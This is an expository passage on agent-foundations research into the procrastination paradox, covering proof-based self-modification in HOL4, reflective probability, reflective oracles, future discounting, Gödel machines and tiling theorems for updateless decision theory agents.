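### A computer-checked version

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a form of this idea, called model polymorphism, in HOL4, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). The paper's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that decides which replacements to allow. It installs an update only with a proof that the new version is safe. A version is "safe for t updates" if it and any later versions it permits behave safely through t replacements.

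Instead of the theories PA(n), Fallenstein and Kumar use assumptions about inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Their theorem concerns a copy of HOL defined inside HOL. Suppose this inner copy proves, for all t, that a version is safe for t updates if there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Then the version is in fact safe for t updates if there are t+1 of them. The outer system always needs one more cardinal than the inner one, but each update also leaves one fewer update to consider, so the same principle works again inside the next proof. This approach has to assume that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals for every finite n. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinite set, would be enough, and that set theorists commonly study this assumption.

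The project also had a practical motive. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that working only on the theory might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The implementation did run into unexpected difficulties, mostly because of how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object at once. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

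Open Philanthropy's external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and knew of no earlier general-purpose proof assistant that supported such reasoning in towers of any height. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and had apparently not built the working proof checker inside HOL that the operating system in their example would need. The results therefore support the logic of the method more than its usefulness in practice.

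Other systems allow self-modification by requiring a weaker guarantee. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a proof checker that accepts a replacement for itself if the user proves that the new checker accepts only statements that the old one could already prove. Milawa never has to establish that provable statements are true, but the replacement cannot prove anything the old checker could not. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules if a proof shows that the change preserves existing behaviour. A language model or a person can propose the change, and the proof checker Lean verifies each proof. For example, the interpreter accepts a rule that gives a meaning to using a number as if it were a function, but rejects one that would double every numerical result. A program can also change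 the test for accepting changes, but only with approval from the level above. Amin lists the theory of repeated reasoning about one's own proofs among the open questions for such systems.

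## Probabilistic agents, and whether the paradox matters

The systems described so far rely on formal proof but limit what an agent may conclude from its successor's proofs. Another approach has the agent assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own reasoning, instead of proving them. Löb's theorem concerns provability, so it does not directly apply to such an agent, but the agent can still put off pressing the button forever.

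### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate for its own truth, because the predicate would let one write the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents work by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showing that a language can nevertheless contain a function P for its own probabilities.

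P has to behave as if someone had spread a total weight of 1 over the models of a theory, with P(φ) being the weight of the models in which φ holds. Every theorem then has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0. P must also describe itself correctly. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, Christiano and colleagues require that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

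So if φ has probability 0.7, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and within any narrower interval around 0.7. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small gap avoids the liar paradox. Take the sentence H, "the probability of H is below 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is H itself, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to H being false, so P(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly 0.3. The system cannot determine which side of 0.3 the value falls on, and it assigns a 30 percent probability to the value being very slightly below.

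*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why such a P exists. Each assignment of probabilities Q has a corresponding set, which contains all the assignments that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about Q. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to every true interval statement about itself. The proof does not show how to compute this assignment. P also has a limit much like the one on Herreshoff's waterfall. It satisfies the principle in every case, but it cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it does, because that would lead to a contradiction.

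Fallenstein examined this system in "Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic" (2014) and found, according to Fallenstein and Soares, that it is subject to the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form" as systems based on proof. To see how this can happen, let S(n) stand for "some agent after agent n presses the button", and suppose that agent n presses exactly when P(S(n)) is less than 1.

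1. Suppose that P(S(n)) is less than 1 for some n.
2. If S(n+1) is true, so is S(n). Therefore P(S(n+1)) is no greater than P(S(n)), and it is also less than 1.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(S(n+1)) is less than 1. It is therefore certain that agent n+1 presses.
4. If agent n+1 presses, S(n) is true. So P(S(n)) is 1, which contradicts step 1.

P(S(n)) is therefore 1 for every n, and no agent ever presses, even though the system is certain that one will. This does not produce a contradiction, because the system knows only that P(S(n)) is extremely close to 1. It can still believe that the value is slightly below 1, in which case agent n would press.

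Making the agents less demanding does not remove the paradox. If each agent presses only when the probability of a later press is below 99 percent, the same four steps show that the probability is always at least 99 percent, so again nobody presses.

Using probabilities lets all the agents share the same P without inconsistency, whereas a single theory that trusts its own proofs is inconsistent. But consistency does not prevent procrastination here, just as it did not in Herreshoff's waterfall.

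### Reflective oracles

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. If both players are programs with access to each other's source code, and each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, deal with this by giving programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle.

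The question has the form "is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. Write O(M, p) for the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules for every machine that is sure to halt and return 0 or 1:

- if the probability is greater than p, O(M, p) is 1
- if the probability is less than p, O(M, p) is 0
- if the probability is exactly p, O(M, p) may be either, at random

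The third rule allows an oracle to answer questions about paradoxical machines. For example, a machine might query the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules permit either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, and that agents who use it to maximise expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time.

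To choose between two actions, such an agent asks about a machine that returns 1 with probability

(expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

This exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better. In the button problem, action 1 is waiting and action 0 is pressing. Pressing is worth 1, so the formula reduces to half the value of waiting. That is below one half unless waiting is also worth 1, in which case the actions tie and the oracle's answer may be anything.

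Suppose now that there is an endless line of agents. Let A(i) be 1 if agent i presses, and let B(i) be a machine that is supposed to return 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. The agents' rule is

A(i) = 1 − O(B(i+1), 1)

Agent i must press if B(i+1) returns 1 with probability less than 1. Otherwise it may do either.

B(i) uses the oracle to imitate the machine "A(i) is 1 or B(i+1) returns 1", because running all the later agents would never finish. It queries the oracle on whether that machine's probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then tosses a coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it repeats the query with 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and keeps narrowing the range this way until a toss comes up heads. This procedure halts with probability 1 and returns 1 with the same probability as the machine it imitates.

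Suppose some B(i) returned 1 with probability below 1. The probability for B(i+1) can be no higher, so agent i would have to press. But then B(i) would return 1 for certain, which is a contradiction. Every B(i) must therefore return 1 with probability 1.

This leaves every agent with a tie between pressing and waiting, and the rules allow all of them to wait. If they do, B(0) counts as correct because it matches B(1), B(1) because it matches B(2), and so on, without any of these values depending on an actual press. The matching condition alone would then accept any constant probability, but the agents' rule excludes every constant except 1, which is wrong because nobody presses.

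This result is weaker than the Procrastination Theorem because it only permits endless delay, and other reflective oracles that satisfy the same rules make the first agent press. The result is also not wholly independent of Fallenstein's, since reflective oracles grew out of Christiano's probabilistic logic. Researchers still use reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to construct players that can learn to play well against each other even when they do not know the game.

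Some probabilistic agents escape the paradox. Suppose an agent chooses at random but gives more weight to actions with higher expected utility. Waiting is never worth more than pressing, so if the agent has no other bias, it presses with probability at least one half at each step. After ten steps, the chance that the button is still unpressed is at most 1 in 1,024. The randomness breaks the tie that the oracle left unresolved. But if each step of waiting brought a small benefit, waiting would look slightly better than pressing, and successors that made fewer random errors would press less and less often.

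### A missing base case

The agents' argument has no base case, so the paradox can look like a mere mistake about recursion. Some agent must eventually press the button if the successors come in a well-founded order, meaning one in which every descending path stops after finitely many steps. A finite universe would guarantee such an order, and so would a first agent that built a countdown into its successors.

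The diagnosis is right, but it does not show that the agent reasons invalidly. In Herreshoff's waterfall, each agent's proof is valid and only the axioms are false. The cure has the same drawback as the finite hierarchy of theories, since someone must set a limit on rewrites, or at least a rule that eventually produces one.

### Infinite choices

Another reason to doubt the paradox's importance is that no real agent will face infinitely many decisions. Many methods of reasoning go wrong on infinite decision problems, so a method that fails on this one may still work well in practice.

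In *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report released in January 2015 (MIRI 2015), Fallenstein and Soares reply that a person told about the button recognises at once that waiting fails, even with infinite time, and presses it. In their view, a formal system that waits therefore misses some piece of good human reasoning, and it would be wise to capture that piece before relying on the system.

The appeal to human insight is weaker than it looks. A person notices that every step is the same, so waiting now means waiting forever. An agent that uses plain ZFC can use the same fact, and it presses the button. The hard part is for an agent to keep this insight while also trusting its successors, and it is not obvious that people have solved that problem, since they do procrastinate.

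A better defence is that the button tests proposed designs rather than predicting what any machine will do. If each of infinitely many agents in a system fully trusts the next, the button example shows that the system has false beliefs, whether or not a real agent would ever act on them. A designer who wants to rely on an agent's proofs still has reason to avoid false axioms, because it is hard to know in advance which decisions they will affect.

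### How much the distant future should count

The most constructive objection is that the mathematics is correct but the goal is at fault. A utility function is continuous, in the relevant sense, if for any margin, however small, there is a time after which nothing can change the total utility by more than that margin. The button goal is not continuous, because two histories can agree for a billion steps and still differ in value by 1 if someone presses the button at the next step in only one of them. The discounted rewards that Fallenstein and Soares use with the consistency waterfall are continuous, and Fallenstein suggested that continuity might also make it possible to prove that agents with reflective oracles act well.

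A small change to the button problem shows why this helps. Suppose that after each step of waiting there is a 1 percent chance that the button breaks for good. Then

EU(wait) = 0.99 × EU(whatever the agent does at the next step)

Pressing now is worth 1, while waiting is worth at most 0.99 because no outcome is worth more than 1. The agent therefore presses immediately, however much it trusts its successor.

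Adding the risk of breakage also removes the false value that supported the delay. The original equation allowed any value for waiting forever. Now that value, v, must satisfy v = 0.99v, so it can only be 0, which is correct. If each step of waiting also brought a benefit of 0.005, the equation would become v = 0.99v + 0.005, and waiting forever would be worth 0.5. The agent could compare this with the 1 it gets from pressing, and would not give up its main goal to collect small benefits forever.

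In this example the agent discounts later presses because the button may not last, not because it cares less about them. After 1,000 steps the chance that the button still works is about 4 in 100,000, so even an agent with an "eventually" goal has little at stake in the distant future. This is a good answer to worries about realistic machines, which always face some risk of failure, but it depends on that risk persisting. If an agent could make each step so much safer than the last that it had a 98 percent chance of surviving forever, the far future would matter again.

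Whether an agent's values should themselves discount the future is harder to settle. If an agent's values are continuous, there is some finite time t for which it considers a flourishing civilisation that lasts until t and then dies out almost as good as one that lasts forever. Many people would reject this judgement for every t. An agent with continuous values might give up everything after t for a modest gain before t.

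A weaker condition, called upper semicontinuity, avoids this consequence. It forbids value from dropping at infinity but allows it to jump up. Suppose the agent presses the button at step 10, step 1,000, step 1,000,000 and so on in a series of histories. Each history is worth 1, but they approach the history in which it never presses the button, which is worth 0. The condition rules out this drop. By contrast, histories in which a civilisation dies at ever later times approach one in which it survives forever, and that history may be worth far more than any of them. A designer can therefore care without limit about survival and still exclude the button goal. For goals that an agent simply meets or fails, the condition requires every failure to show up by some finite time, just as a single counterexample refutes a Π1 statement. This excludes the goal that something good happens someday, because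 no finite time can show that it has failed.

### Gödel machines and waiting by default

A persistent risk also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, though for a different reason. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as nearly the same kind of agent as their own, except that its fallback action is to continue unchanged. In the button problem, it therefore waits unless it has proved that pressing is strictly better.

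Suppose the machine uses ZFC and finds a proof that pressing the button is strictly better than waiting. It would then press, and since every step is the same, it would also press at the next step if it waited now. This can be proved in ZFC by tracing the machine's code. Waiting would therefore be worth exactly as much as pressing, which contradicts the first proof. So if ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, and the machine never presses the button.

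This machine delays forever even though it has no trust in its own theory, so excessive trust is not the only cause of endless delay. Using ZFC kept the earlier agent from delaying forever because that agent pressed by default, whereas this one waits by default. The machine would press if it needed only a proof that pressing is at least as good as waiting, because no outcome is worth more than 1. It would also press if the button had a 1 percent chance of breaking, since ZFC could then prove that waiting is worth at most 0.99.

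### Expected-utility agents that tile

Demski and colleagues return to the original aim of tiling, but with agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one version of an agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other. This differs from trust between theories, and it does not imply that the other version's beliefs are true.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on outward behaviour. The proof is that for every policy with self-modification, another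 produces the same behaviour without it, and by fairness the two have the same utility.

They find this result unsatisfying because all the decisions come from a single calculation, so no version of the agent has to rely on another. In UDT 1.0 the agent chooses each action separately and may be unsure what it will do elsewhere, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, even though pressing green both times would pay more, and so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

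For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues first assume that such failures don't occur, and they admit that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their main theorem replaces this assumption with several more specific conditions. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but not which actions this will produce. Its best choice in one situation still looks best when it takes into account its best choice in another. Each self-modification changes a single response, cannot trigger further modifications, and has the same value as behaving that way without the modification. Finally, the agent must value its own future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best available option. Under these conditions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

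Demski and colleagues compare the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think it comes close to violating the principle that a parent should not need to predict its successor.

None of these theorems rules out endless delay. Waiting at the button changes no code, so an agent can procrastinate without ever preferring to modify itself. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses if it correctly values never pressing at 0. UDT 1.0 considers one step at a time, so if it is certain that a later version will press, it values waiting and pressing equally. That certainty may be false, because the probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs.

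The proposed improvements do not yet settle the matter. The proof for UDT 1.0 needs an agent that can reason about its own expectations, and Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's probabilistic framework, in which Fallenstein found the paradox, as one way to make this rigorous. They place more hope in logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them, but have only conjectures about how to obtain a tiling theorem from it. They also expect some limits on self-modification to remain in any realistic version, because an agent cannot learn from experience whether an infinite chain of modifications was a good idea when it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.
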